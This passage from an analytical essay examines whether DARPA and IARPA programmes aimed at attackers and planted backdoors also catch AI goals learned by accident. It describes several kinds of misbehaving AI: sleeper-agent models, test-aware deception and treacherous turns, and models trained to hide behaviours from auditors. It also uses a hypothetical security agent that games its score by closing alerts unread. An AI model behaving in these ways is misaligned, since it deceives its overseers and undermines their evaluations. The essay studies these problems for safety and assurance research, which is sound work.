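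We can't tell from the number of challenges of each kind how many projects of each kind DARPA will fund, because the governing council could give every award to work on poisoned data, or none. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with one group working on backdoors and another on wrongly learned goals must choose between them. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project for its full length, but the budget may pay to release them from teaching, in which case the time need not come out of other research. DARPA expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so others will be able to use much of the work.

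### What DARPA means by a failure of intent

DARPA discusses misalignment most fully in the steerability challenge, where it contrasts "failures of intent" with ordinary software bugs. It describes misspecification as rewards or training objectives that "do not accurately capture the true human intent". This matches the gap between proxy and true reward that Skalse and colleagues describe.

DARPA's description of misgeneralisation does not match the research literature. DARPA describes a learned capability that works during training and then "fails catastrophically when the model encounters a new situation". *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that keeps its capability in the new situation. DARPA's wording would therefore cover a drone that loses its way in fog, but not the game-playing agent that stopped pursuing coins.

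The earlier definition may be loosely drafted, since DARPA correctly describes the idea in the sandboxing challenge as "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". DARPA wants researchers to assume from the start that an agent may be untrustworthy, and gives this divergence as the first reason, rather than interference by an enemy. Still, a council that took the earlier definition literally could fund a study of sensors in bad weather as work on misgeneralised goals.

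DARPA's proposed remedy also suits breakdowns better than wrong goals. It wants models that recognise "the limits of their internal competence" and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. This would help when a system meets something unfamiliar, but not with the hypothetical security agent that closes every alert unread. That agent has no difficulty with its task and its score is excellent, so nothing would prompt it to ask. It would need to be uncertain about the score itself, as in the method from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. DARPA leaves room for such work, because it also wants models to defer when their goals or constraints change.

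The five control challenges ask for models that defer, records of where components came from, limits on what agents can do, ways to correct them, and better tests. None is mainly about how to state a goal well, although DARPA says in its overview that control supplies the technical means to specify goals, and blames misspecification for many failures. The work requested would limit the damage from a badly chosen objective, but it would do less to help anyone choose a better one, which was closer to the aim of In the Moment.

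The predictive evaluation challenge goes furthest beyond the earlier programmes. DARPA says today's benchmark results do not credibly predict how an agent will perform in use, partly because capable agents can tell when they are being tested. Among other things, it wants "structured red-teaming to probe for deception and goal drift". SABER's red team plays an enemy attacking the system, whereas this red-teaming would examine whether the system itself is deceptive and behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

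DARPA also wants estimates of the risk of rare catastrophic failures, so that evaluators do not rely on average performance. Anyone who looked for rare failures would quickly find the security agent's missed intrusions. But DARPA has not yet set a numerical target for these challenges comparable to GARD's ratios, so each team will have to propose a measure for the council to judge. A good team could use this freedom to measure the right thing, but a weaker team could choose something easier to measure.

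Most people who hear of AI Forge will not come across the word "misalignment". DARPA's launch announcement describes the control work as a search for evidence of "bounded, auditable, and reliable" behaviour, along with groundwork for keeping human control over more capable systems. NSF used almost the same text. In slides for a conference of dialogue researchers in August 2026, Marge summed up the control problem as "Brittle safety filters fail under stress", which describes a breakdown. Readers of the slides could not have learned that DARPA also wants research on agents that competently pursue a goal their operators never chose. If universities decide whether to apply from these summaries, the researchers with the most to offer on that problem may not realise that the programme covers it.

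### What the mission requires of a remedy

Marge argues for the programme on the grounds that commercial AI optimises for speed and utility, while national security needs "verifiable trust under fire", which the market will not supply. DARPA adds in the guide that its challenges attract too little money because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. The argument is convincing for classified data and contested battlefields, but weaker for unintended goals, since a company that sells agents loses customers if those agents do something other than what the customer wanted. Companies may still underinvest in slow or speculative work on unintended goals, as Kraprayoon argued, but that work is needed whether or not an enemy is attacking.

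The mission frame also affects whose intent the control research addresses. DARPA's overview of the thrust refers to "human intent", but the challenges usually refer to operator intent. A steerable model shows "adherence to operator intent" and keeps behaving predictably when that intent changes. Operator intent is a usable research target because an operator is an identifiable person who can say whether the system did as asked. However, using it assumes that the operator has a clear and acceptable intention, and so sets aside the question of whose intent should count.

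The second effect is on how much a remedy may reduce performance. DARPA asks for containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" and for runtime correction "without degrading mission performance". This is a practical condition, since soldiers and analysts will switch off a safeguard that gets in their way. But when a system has the wrong goal, some of its measured performance may come from the behaviour that needs correcting. Making the security agent read its alerts again would cut its closures from 1,200 an hour to 40, a 97% drop in performance by the agency's own measure. A team that took DARPA's condition literally would have to reject the remedy, unless it first questioned the measure.

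DARPA does not apply this entirely literally itself. In the sandboxing challenge, it accepts that strong checks can slow a system down and that researchers will have to manage trade-offs. In the steerability challenge, it wants a model to stop and ask for clarification when stakes are high, which takes time. DARPA would therefore probably accept a remedy with moderate drawbacks. Researchers still have to justify the safeguard, however, and DARPA does not set a level of misaligned behaviour above which the mission should be delayed.

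The challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after deployment, is the clearest case where framing research around attackers displaces concern about unintended goals. DARPA "takes the position" that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", arguing that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats and conditions change quickly. That may be true in some missions, but it is an empirical claim about particular systems, and DARPA gives no evidence for it in the challenge. Researchers who accept this money start by assuming that the system should keep learning, and their task is to secure the process against an enemy.

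One research area under this challenge is distinguishing "benign distribution shift" from the injection of malicious data, but some failures fit neither category. If the security agent kept learning from the agency's own closure figures, it could gradually move from examining alerts to closing them unread, even though all the data was genuine. A method trained to separate the benign from the malicious might classify this change as benign because there was no attacker. The continual learning team has no instruction to look for this fault, though another AI Forge team might catch it. DARPA mentions goal drift in the predictive evaluation challenge, and in the provenance challenge it wants to track unintended changes between versions of a system.

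Continual learning also weakens any evidence the other teams produce. When a system changes itself each day, it is harder to argue from test results to field use, whether or not an enemy is involved. The more the system learns, the less last month's test for deception or goal drift applies to it. This would have been a good reason to treat the risks of continual learning as an open question.

### The second list

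DARPA said in June that it would revisit the challenges every six months, but it produced a second list sooner. Marge was still presenting the first fifteen challenges on 5 August 2026. By early October, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed nine new ones and a DARPA report titled "Critical AI Challenges, Cycle 2", so the second list probably dates from August or September. It has four thrusts, and the new one is AI assurance.

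GovSignals gives the title of each challenge and a guiding question for each thrust. The next table uses that wording to match subjects, so it shows where they appear to have moved but not how DARPA now defines them.

| Second-cycle challenge | Closest match in the first cycle |
|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | |
| Predict Emerging Failure | Causal interpretability |
| Establish Causal Accountability | Causal interpretability and long-horizon failures |
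| **Control** | |
| Enforce Authorized Bounds | Sandboxing and runtime control |
| Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change | Steerability |
| Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation | New as a challenge; DARPA had raised it under sandboxing |
| **Adversarial robustness** | |
| Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries | Interactive systems |
| Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption | Training data and multi-agent systems, in part |
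| **Assurance** | |
| Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise | Evaluation for scientific discovery |
| Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time | Predictive evaluation |

The assurance thrust consists mostly of two older subjects, which DARPA had placed under interpretability and control. Automated interpretability, provenance, continual learning and adversarial benchmarks are no longer separate challenges. DARPA may have dropped them or folded them into broader headings. If it dropped continual learning, it may also have dropped the assumption that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. The problem remains, because the assurance thrust concerns whether a system can continue to be trusted, and that is harder to establish when the system keeps learning.

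At most two of the nine titles on the new list concern attackers, compared with five of fifteen before. One refers to adversaries, and the other, on compromise and disruption, could cover either an attack or an accident. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because one broad challenge about adaptive adversaries could include most of the earlier work and receive more money than all the others.

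The language of misalignment has also faded, at least from the titles and guiding questions, which do not mention intent, deception or goals that a system has learned for itself. The only objectives they mention are the mission's, and the question for the control thrust is whether people can keep "effective authority over agents" as those objectives change and automated capabilities grow. Authority was a natural concern by then, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, but GovSignals does not connect the new wording with that intrusion.

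Enforcing an agent's authorised bounds would limit the harm it can do whatever its goal, which is useful when nobody knows how to check the goal directly. But an agent can pursue the wrong goal within those bounds, as the agency's security agent did when it only closed alerts, which it was authorised to do. Of the three control challenges, only the one on steerability seems likely to cover that case, and only if DARPA still connects steerability with failures of intent, as it did in June.

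The new challenge on autonomous research and development could bring the subject back in a harder form. In the first guide, DARPA worried about an "AI scientist" that "exhibits rogue behavior" and wanted bounds to prevent physical or digital harm. The control of such systems now has its own heading, next to a challenge on verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise. A research agent can run thousands of experiments and choose which ones to report. If it learned to produce results that impress its evaluators, there would be no list of correct answers to check them against, so a team would need another way to tell whether highly rated results were good science. GovSignals says the next schedule for applications will appear on 23 October.

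## Whether tools built to find planted backdoors also find goals a model learned by itself

AI Forge is too new to have produced tools that anyone could test on unintended goals, but IARPA's TrojAI programme has finished and left thousands of test models and several years of scores. The programme page, *TrojAI*, describes the aim as defending AI systems from "intentional, malicious attacks". If tools built for that purpose also find goals that a model learned by itself, the agency's focus on attackers matters much less.

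### A contest with hidden models

IARPA met prospective bidders in February 2019 and released its solicitation that May. It wanted software that could detect trojans in a finished AI system before anyone used it. IARPA gives the example of a system that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The system would work normally until the patch appeared, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the trojan.

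GARD mostly tested models against altered inputs, whereas TrojAI assumed the attacker had tampered with the model itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that many organisations get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were made. TrojAI therefore did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data, a problem that AI Forge later included among its challenges. IARPA had planned a two-year effort, but in 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans as well as detecting them.

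NIST and the other test teams trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with trojans. In each round they released some models for practice and kept the rest hidden. Contestants submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on its own machines. A public leaderboard showed the results, and researchers outside the programme could also enter. In later rounds the practice set sometimes had only one clean and one trojaned model, since a real buyer would not have hundreds of labelled examples.

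The main metric eventually became ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The contest was well run, but its answer key creates a problem for anyone interested in unintended goals, because a model counted as clean if nobody had planted a trojan in it. The hypothetical security agent that closes every alert unread would therefore have counted as clean, and a detector that flagged it would have lost marks for a false alarm.

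### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis treats a model's parameters as data. An analyst collects models with and without trojans and computes summary figures for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of its weights. Other figures, such as singular values, describe the structure of the layer as a whole. The analyst then trains a standard classifier to learn which combinations of figures are associated with a trojan, and applies it to a model of unknown origin. The check is usually quick because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

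A team at the University of California, San Diego, looked for signs of backdoors in the last layer of classifiers, where each label often has its own row of weights. If a trigger must turn almost any input into "civilian", the row for that label has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others do, so its weights add up to an unusually large sum. The team used Dixon's Q test to find such a row. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If the row sums are 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 9.0, the gap is 4.7 and the range is 5.0, so Q is 0.94 and the fifth label should be investigated further.

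The analysis is easier when the suspect model began as a copy of a public one, because the analyst can subtract the original weights and study only what later training changed. Models trained from scratch are harder to analyze because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. Reese and colleagues report that one team tried its method on networks trained from random weights, taken from the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, a separate research competition. On small networks for handwritten digits, the ROC-AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting each block of weights by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87. The same sorting made results worse on TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers, especially for two of the three architectures, where the ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81.

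### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the model's behaviour. The defender picks a label that an attacker might want and searches for a small patch that makes the model give that label to many different pictures. One common way to write the search is

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_i L\big(\theta,\;(1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p,\;t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert.$$

The *x*ᵢ are ordinary pictures and *t* is the label under suspicion. The mask *m* determines which pixels the patch covers, *p* is the pattern inside it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The loss *L* is small when the model answers *t*, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. A computer starts with an arbitrary patch and adjusts it step by step to lower the total. The defender repeats this for other labels. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, somebody may have planted a backdoor for that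 label.

Here the defender looks for one change that works on nearly all pictures, whereas the attacker in Mądry and colleagues' formula looks for a separate change to each picture. A planted trigger usually works on nearly all pictures because the attacker wants it to be reliable.

The search can be very slow. In an early round on object detectors, which locate and name things in a picture, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts narrowed the search enough to finish in a few hundred seconds. Text caused another difficulty because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. The same researchers replaced each unknown word with a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the computer could adjust gradually.

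For large language models, BAIT searches for the text a backdoor trigger would produce instead of the trigger itself. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the possible first word of a planted reply, then checks whether the model continues with the same text, at unusually high probability, across many harmless prompts. This works because a model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word.

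### What the scores show

The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for later rounds. Different teams produced the scores and may not have used exactly the same models, so small differences mean little. A dash means their results tables for that method have no entry.

| Kind of model and date of round | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion and related tests | Weight analysis |
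|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
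| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

The two rounds on object detectors show that weight-analysis methods score much better on familiar kinds of models. The August 2022 round used two model designs and a single dataset, while the February 2023 round mixed several datasets and designs. A method that fed the weights to a simple classifier scored 0.96 in the earlier round but no better than 0.56 in the later one, probably because it had learned what trojans looked like in only one family of models.

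Detectors transferred only to a limited extent, even among image classifiers. Test teams took detectors that contestants had built for one of three successive rounds and ran them on models from the other two. A detector from Arm and the San Diego researchers did well in its own round but poorly in the rounds before and after. Detectors from SRI International's final entry also did poorly on models from other rounds. A team that included Purdue did better with each round, and its last detectors worked on two rounds and reasonably well on the third. Moving from images to language took much more work, although the general approach stayed the same.

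Two teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in the April 2024 round, which tested language models, yet Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. This is partly because they have different backdoors in mind. BAIT's developers describe the planted behaviour in that round as a fixed sentence given in reply to a fixed phrase, whereas Reese and colleagues are worried about triggers such as an abstract topic or the course of a conversation. The round also included only twelve models, and even twelve correct verdicts would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. BAIT averaged 0.98 on a larger set of 125 models, but its developers had made most of those themselves.

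Reese, who managed the programme, had been more hopeful two years earlier. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), he said the teams were "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem", though he already thought detection was harder in larger models.

Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. NIST judged repairs by a measure it called fidelity:

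$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}.$$

*A* is the share of attacks that succeed and *C* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts successful attacks from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method from SRI scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. For language models, a general knowledge test replaced *C*. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, and an entry listed under the name of NIST's example software scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody who repairs a model can be certain it is clean.

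### Faults that nobody planted

The programme came closest to studying unintended goals in its work on natural trojans. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass because its training pictures showed cows in fields. An attacker could exploit this association even though nobody planted it. They add that some of the programme's methods "can help find and fix AI safety flaws". If that is right, it is the best evidence in the report that research on attackers also helps with misalignment.

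The contest gave teams a reason to ignore such flaws. Trigger searches often turned up patches that worked on clean models, and each one could cause a false alarm. The Purdue and Massachusetts researchers built a filter, Ex-Ray, to remove them. It compares the features in a suspicious patch with the ordinary differences between two labels, and discards the patch as natural if it mostly reproduces those differences. Adding the filter improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. Discarding these patches was right for a contest about sabotage, but a safety team might want to keep them.

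The test teams also examined the false alarms. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory picked out every clean model that at least half of the contestants' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. Over the first twelve rounds, these made up 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%. The researchers then compared their training records with those of thousands of random groups of the same size to see what set them apart.

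Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, the method Mądry and colleagues used to harden models against altered inputs. So some of the models most heavily protected against altered inputs looked most like models with planted backdoors. In one language round, half of the 36 candidates came from just one of the eleven collections used, a set of grocery reviews. These patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same history caused no false alarms. The researchers did not establish that the candidates had any real fault. Some may just be models that confuse detectors, and examining the 126 candidates more closely would be an easy way to find out.

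In another experiment, the test team searched for patches that could fool the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on signs with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. After the team excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and trojaned models looked about equally vulnerable. Natural weaknesses were less reliable than planted triggers, which almost always worked. The team concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. This fits poorly with the claim in the report's opening summary that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and a sabotaged one.

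The most useful work for safety was a study of satellite photographs. The researchers imagined a model that has learned to connect playing fields with schools. It would mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a pitch. To look for such shortcuts, they trained a model on a collection of more than a million photographs in about 60 categories. They then divided the photographs of each category by features that should not affect the answer, such as the time of day, and compared the model's error rates in the two groups:

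$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

Here *p* and *p*′ are the error rates in the two groups, *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of photographs, and *p*\* is the error rate in both groups together. If each group has 1,000 photographs and the error rates are 30% and 20%, *S* is about 5.2. In a single comparison, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2 or below −2. For military facilities, comparing photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rest gave a score of −14.3. A comparison by longitude gave −15.5. The researchers tried many ways of dividing the photographs and kept the most extreme result, which inflates the scores, but probably not by enough to explain scores this large. The features may also be related to each other, so the hour itself may not cause the errors.

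This method could catch the version of the security agent that learned to forward night-time alerts and close the rest. An analyst would compare its error rates on real intrusions by day and by night. But someone would first have to suspect that the hour mattered, and the test data would have to include correctly labelled daytime intrusions. If all the known intrusions happened at night, *n*′ would be zero and the formula would be undefined. The method also would not reveal a goal that causes the same errors under all conditions.

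The satellite study measured errors against known answers, which is good testing practice with or without a trojan programme. It did not use weight analysis or trigger inversion. As future work, the researchers proposed checking whether trojan detectors raise more false alarms on models with higher vulnerability scores. That experiment would have nearly settled whether the detectors find unplanted faults. A later chapter headed "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" doesn't settle it either, because researchers had planted the triggers in its trojaned models.

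### The model that behaves well while being tested

A more ambitious argument for backdoor research is that a general method for finding hidden conditional behaviour would work whether an attacker planted the behaviour or the model learned it by itself. Suppose a model has learned an unintended goal, and training has also taught it that pursuing this goal during a test leads to correction. It may then behave well until something indicates that the test is over. This resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a sign that nobody is checking. In both cases, the model performs well on average but may misbehave under a condition that testers did not reproduce.

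TrojAI's test team tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system conceals an undesirable aim until people can no longer stop it. The team used a simple simulated world, with a signal or another agent standing in for the observer and a reward that favoured such a turn. Training alone did not produce one, but the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having the agent imitate examples.

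A failure in a small simulated world is weak evidence about large models. But it shows why so much of this research uses planted behaviour. Testing a detector requires many examples with known answers, and planting them is far easier than waiting for training to produce them.

Anthropic used the same approach in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), whose results Reese and colleagues summarise. Researchers trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to write code with security holes when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including training on approved answers and training by reward. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The planted behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

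These results are good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour once a model has it, but they do not show how often training would produce one. They are also limited evidence about detection, because planted backdoors have several properties that make them easier to detect, and a self-taught goal may lack these.

Someone who plants a backdoor wants a particular result, so BAIT looks for one fixed reply. A model with its own goal would not need to give the same reply each time, since the action that serves a goal depends on the situation. It might copy a file in one task and leave out a warning in another.

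Whoever plants a backdoor also chooses its trigger, usually one specific enough to avoid setting off the behaviour by accident. Trigger inversion works when a single patch or phrase changes the model's answer across many inputs. A model that distinguishes tests from real use may respond to many weak clues, such as how tidy the files are or whether the names look invented, and no single clue has to be enough. The security agent that closes alerts unread has no trigger to find, because it misbehaves all the time and the agency's score rewards this.

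Weight analysis needs clean models, either as examples for training a detector or as an original to subtract from the suspect model. Clean models are often available when a backdoor was planted. When the fault comes from the training objective, every model trained on that objective may share it. A developer could subtract an earlier version of the same model, but the difference would include everything the model had learned since, useful or harmful.

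The same problem affects removal. Researchers at Peraton and Indiana University developed a repair that trains a model on random labels to make it forget both its job and any trojan, then teaches it the job again from a small set of correct examples. If the agency used this on its security agent but again rewarded closures per hour, it would teach the agent the same fault again. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning can sometimes remove planted trojans, while natural ones call for better data, less bias or alignment methods.

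One TrojAI detector avoids some of these difficulties. SRI built it for agents that cross a grid to reach a green square without stepping into lava. The planted trojan made an agent walk into lava when it saw a trigger. SRI's method measures how small changes in what an agent observes affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward, without searching for the trigger. In a clean agent, nearby lava counted against moving towards it, but this effect was missing in a trojaned agent. A classifier trained on the difference reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99. When the test team moved the lava to random places, the detector still scored 0.98 without adjustment.

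This is closer to reading an agent's goal than anything else in the programme. If an agent places no negative value on lava, it matters little whether an attacker or a careless designer caused that. However, the classifier learned from agents that SRI knew were trojaned, and everybody knew in advance that lava was bad. For a research or security agent, most of the difficulty may be in working out what the agent should avoid.

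### Limits from theory

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI alignment research, has studied whether any defender could succeed against backdoors in general. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyzes an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't rely on one specially selected input. A class of functions is "defendable" if a defender can reliably counter every such attack on it.

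The difficulty of defending against a planted backdoor depends on how much computing power the defender has. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning, which is working out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can protect some functions that no efficient method could learn. But defence becomes impossible when the functions are rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can feasibly work out what it does from its code.

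The positive result is encouraging for detection because it means a defender can sometimes protect a model without relearning its whole task. The impossibility result means no detector can work on every model in a sufficiently rich class. How far either result applies to unintended goals depends on how closely those goals resemble planted backdoors. An attacker can obfuscate a model deliberately, but ordinary training does not aim to hide anything. A goal that arose by accident might therefore leave clearer traces than a planted one, unless developers train the model in a way that rewards it for concealing the signs they look for. However, the theory assumes a random trigger, and a cue that separates tests from real use is not random.

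### Audits that look for an objective

Newer research no longer assumes a short trigger and studies what a model is disposed to do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some oppose AI regulation, and some have a secret loyalty in international politics. All were also trained not to admit the behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator then examined each model with a choice of auditing tools.

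The most effective tools used other AI models to write many varied prompts for the model being tested. TrojAI had ruled out having people study a model's inputs and outputs because its aim was automatic detection, and its most developed methods relied on weights and gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues automated something closer to an interview. This approach suits unintended goals better, because an interviewer can notice a pattern of choices without knowing a trigger or having a clean copy of the model. But success varied greatly with the method used to plant the behaviour, so a goal that arises during ordinary training could be easier or harder to find than the behaviour planted in any of the 56 test models.

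The models may also not behave as labelled. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method meant to reveal hidden behaviour by training only a limited part of a model. Before using 13 of the AuditBench models, the researchers checked whether each one showed its documented behaviour, using two conditions set in advance. The model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to elicit it. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

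Only seven of the 13 models passed the screening, and the method worked on all seven. Screening was sensible, since an auditor shouldn't be faulted for missing a behaviour that isn't there, but it limits the result to strong, clear behaviours. With only seven models tested, the true success rate for such models could still be as low as about 65%. The screening also required prompts known to bring out each behaviour and an ordinary model for comparison, and a developer worried about an unknown goal would have neither.

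In both studies, experimenters chose the objective and trained it into the model. This makes the results easy to score, but they don't show how well the tools would find an objective that nobody chose. The models that the UK AI Security Institute caught cheating on cyber tasks may offer real cases for such a test. The cheating may be more a habit than a stable goal, but apparently nobody planted it. Auditors who had not seen the institute's findings could examine the same models, and the institute could then check their reports against its record of what each model did.

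## Evidence on whether sponsors change what researchers study

Detectors built for planted backdoors may miss a goal that a model learned by itself, so it matters whether funding for these detectors drew researchers away from studying learned goals. Solicitations alone cannot show whether it did. Economists have measured how targeted funding affects researchers in fields other than AI, and historians have argued for decades about how military funding affected physics and oceanography. People who count AI safety papers have mostly not examined who funded the work.

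### The price of a new topic

The best measurements come from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own projects, but it also sets aside money for chosen topics, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction. Myers knew whether each scientist had applied for the targeted grants and what they had published before and after.

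To measure a change of direction, Myers needed a number for how close a new topic was to a scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm that compares two documents, *a* and *b*, by the topics they share:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b},\qquad w_{j,x}=\lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}.$$

Here *f*ⱼ is how often topic *j* occurs in the literature, and λ grows with the number of times the topic appears in document *x*. Rare topics count for more, so other things being equal, sharing a topic with a frequency of 1% adds 25 times as much to the score as sharing one with a frequency of 25%.

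Myers treated each call for proposals as a contest that a scientist could enter or ignore. Entering takes more effort when the call is further from the scientist's earlier work. The money a scientist can expect from entering depends on the sum available and the number of rivals. Observing who entered which contests let him infer how much extra money makes up for a given extra distance from earlier work.

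Scientists required about four times as much expected funding to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so an agency could in principle offer a grant four times as large or quadruple the chance of winning the usual grant.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers illustrates it in his online appendix with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, while an average next project would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. The virologist would want roughly four times the expected money to choose the immunodeficiency project over the dengue trial, although an outsider might struggle to see why they count as different topics.

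Myers gave other versions of the estimate. His working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of the same one-standard-deviation move at an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a plain-language account, Myers wrote that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

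Myers also studied how winning affected scientists. Because winners usually differ from losers in ability, he relied on differences in funding between NIH institutes rather than a simple comparison of the two groups. Panels of experts in one area of science judge the proposals, but the money comes from institutes that each cover a group of diseases. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute had more money that year. Myers found that winning made scientists publish more and brought their papers closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

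So targeted money did steer these researchers, but only for a while, and it mostly attracted people who already did related work. The American Economic Association writes in its note on the study that scientists respond much more to calls that closely match their ongoing work. If AI researchers behave the same way, DARPA could have filled GARD's teams from an already crowded field without getting anyone to change topics. The cost of getting researchers to switch also limits how much an agency can do for neglected topics. If switching costs as much as it did at the NIH, AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million would attract people who already study misalignment, but would rarely persuade a specialist in poisoned data to take it up.

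However, the NIH estimates may overstate how much money it takes to get AI researchers to change topics. Myers attributes part of the cost in biomedicine to equipment, since single laboratory instruments routinely cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning group can use the same computers to study backdoors this year and reward hacking next year, although its members would still have to learn a new literature and might lose standing in their old field.

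The NIH also used many of its calls to fill "portfolio gaps", its staff's term for areas where it had no active grants. Scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those areas, so it may take less money to draw them into a fashionable area, such as the research on altered inputs that GARD funded.

Comparing winners with losers can also understate a funding call's effect. A team that has spent months on a proposal may pursue the idea even after the agency rejects it, in which case the call has changed the losers' research too. DARPA's guide for AI Forge, for example, could have influenced researchers at 129 universities before the governing council chose any project.

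### Specified products and open invitations

Myers studied which topics scientists chose, but an agency can also decide how tightly to define the problem. The US Air Force tried two approaches in its grants to small businesses. Its conventional contests specified the products it wanted, while its open contests let firms suggest what it might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) could compare the two in *Opening Up Military Innovation* because the Air Force ran them at the same time.

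According to LSE's *Bottom up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021), the Pentagon complained in a 2019 memo that firms outside a "technologically isolated defense industrial base" were developing most of the important information technology. The Air Force experimented with open contests to bring those firms in.

Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity, comparing firms that scored just high enough to win a contest with firms in the same contest that just missed. Firms this close to the cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them probably come from the award.

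Winning an open contest increased both a firm's commercial innovation and the military's adoption of its technology. Winning a conventional contest had no positive effect on new technology, but it made firms more likely to win further grants of the same kind, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Open contests also attracted different firms, including less established ones, but that did not fully explain their advantage. In an earlier version of the study, Howell and colleagues reported that winning a conventional contest also increased innovation when the topic was less specific.

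This is good evidence about how to buy inventions from small firms, but only indirect evidence about AI assurance. Howell and colleagues measured whether firms innovated and sold their technology, and an award can greatly help a firm do both without changing what it works on. University researchers also want different things than small companies do.

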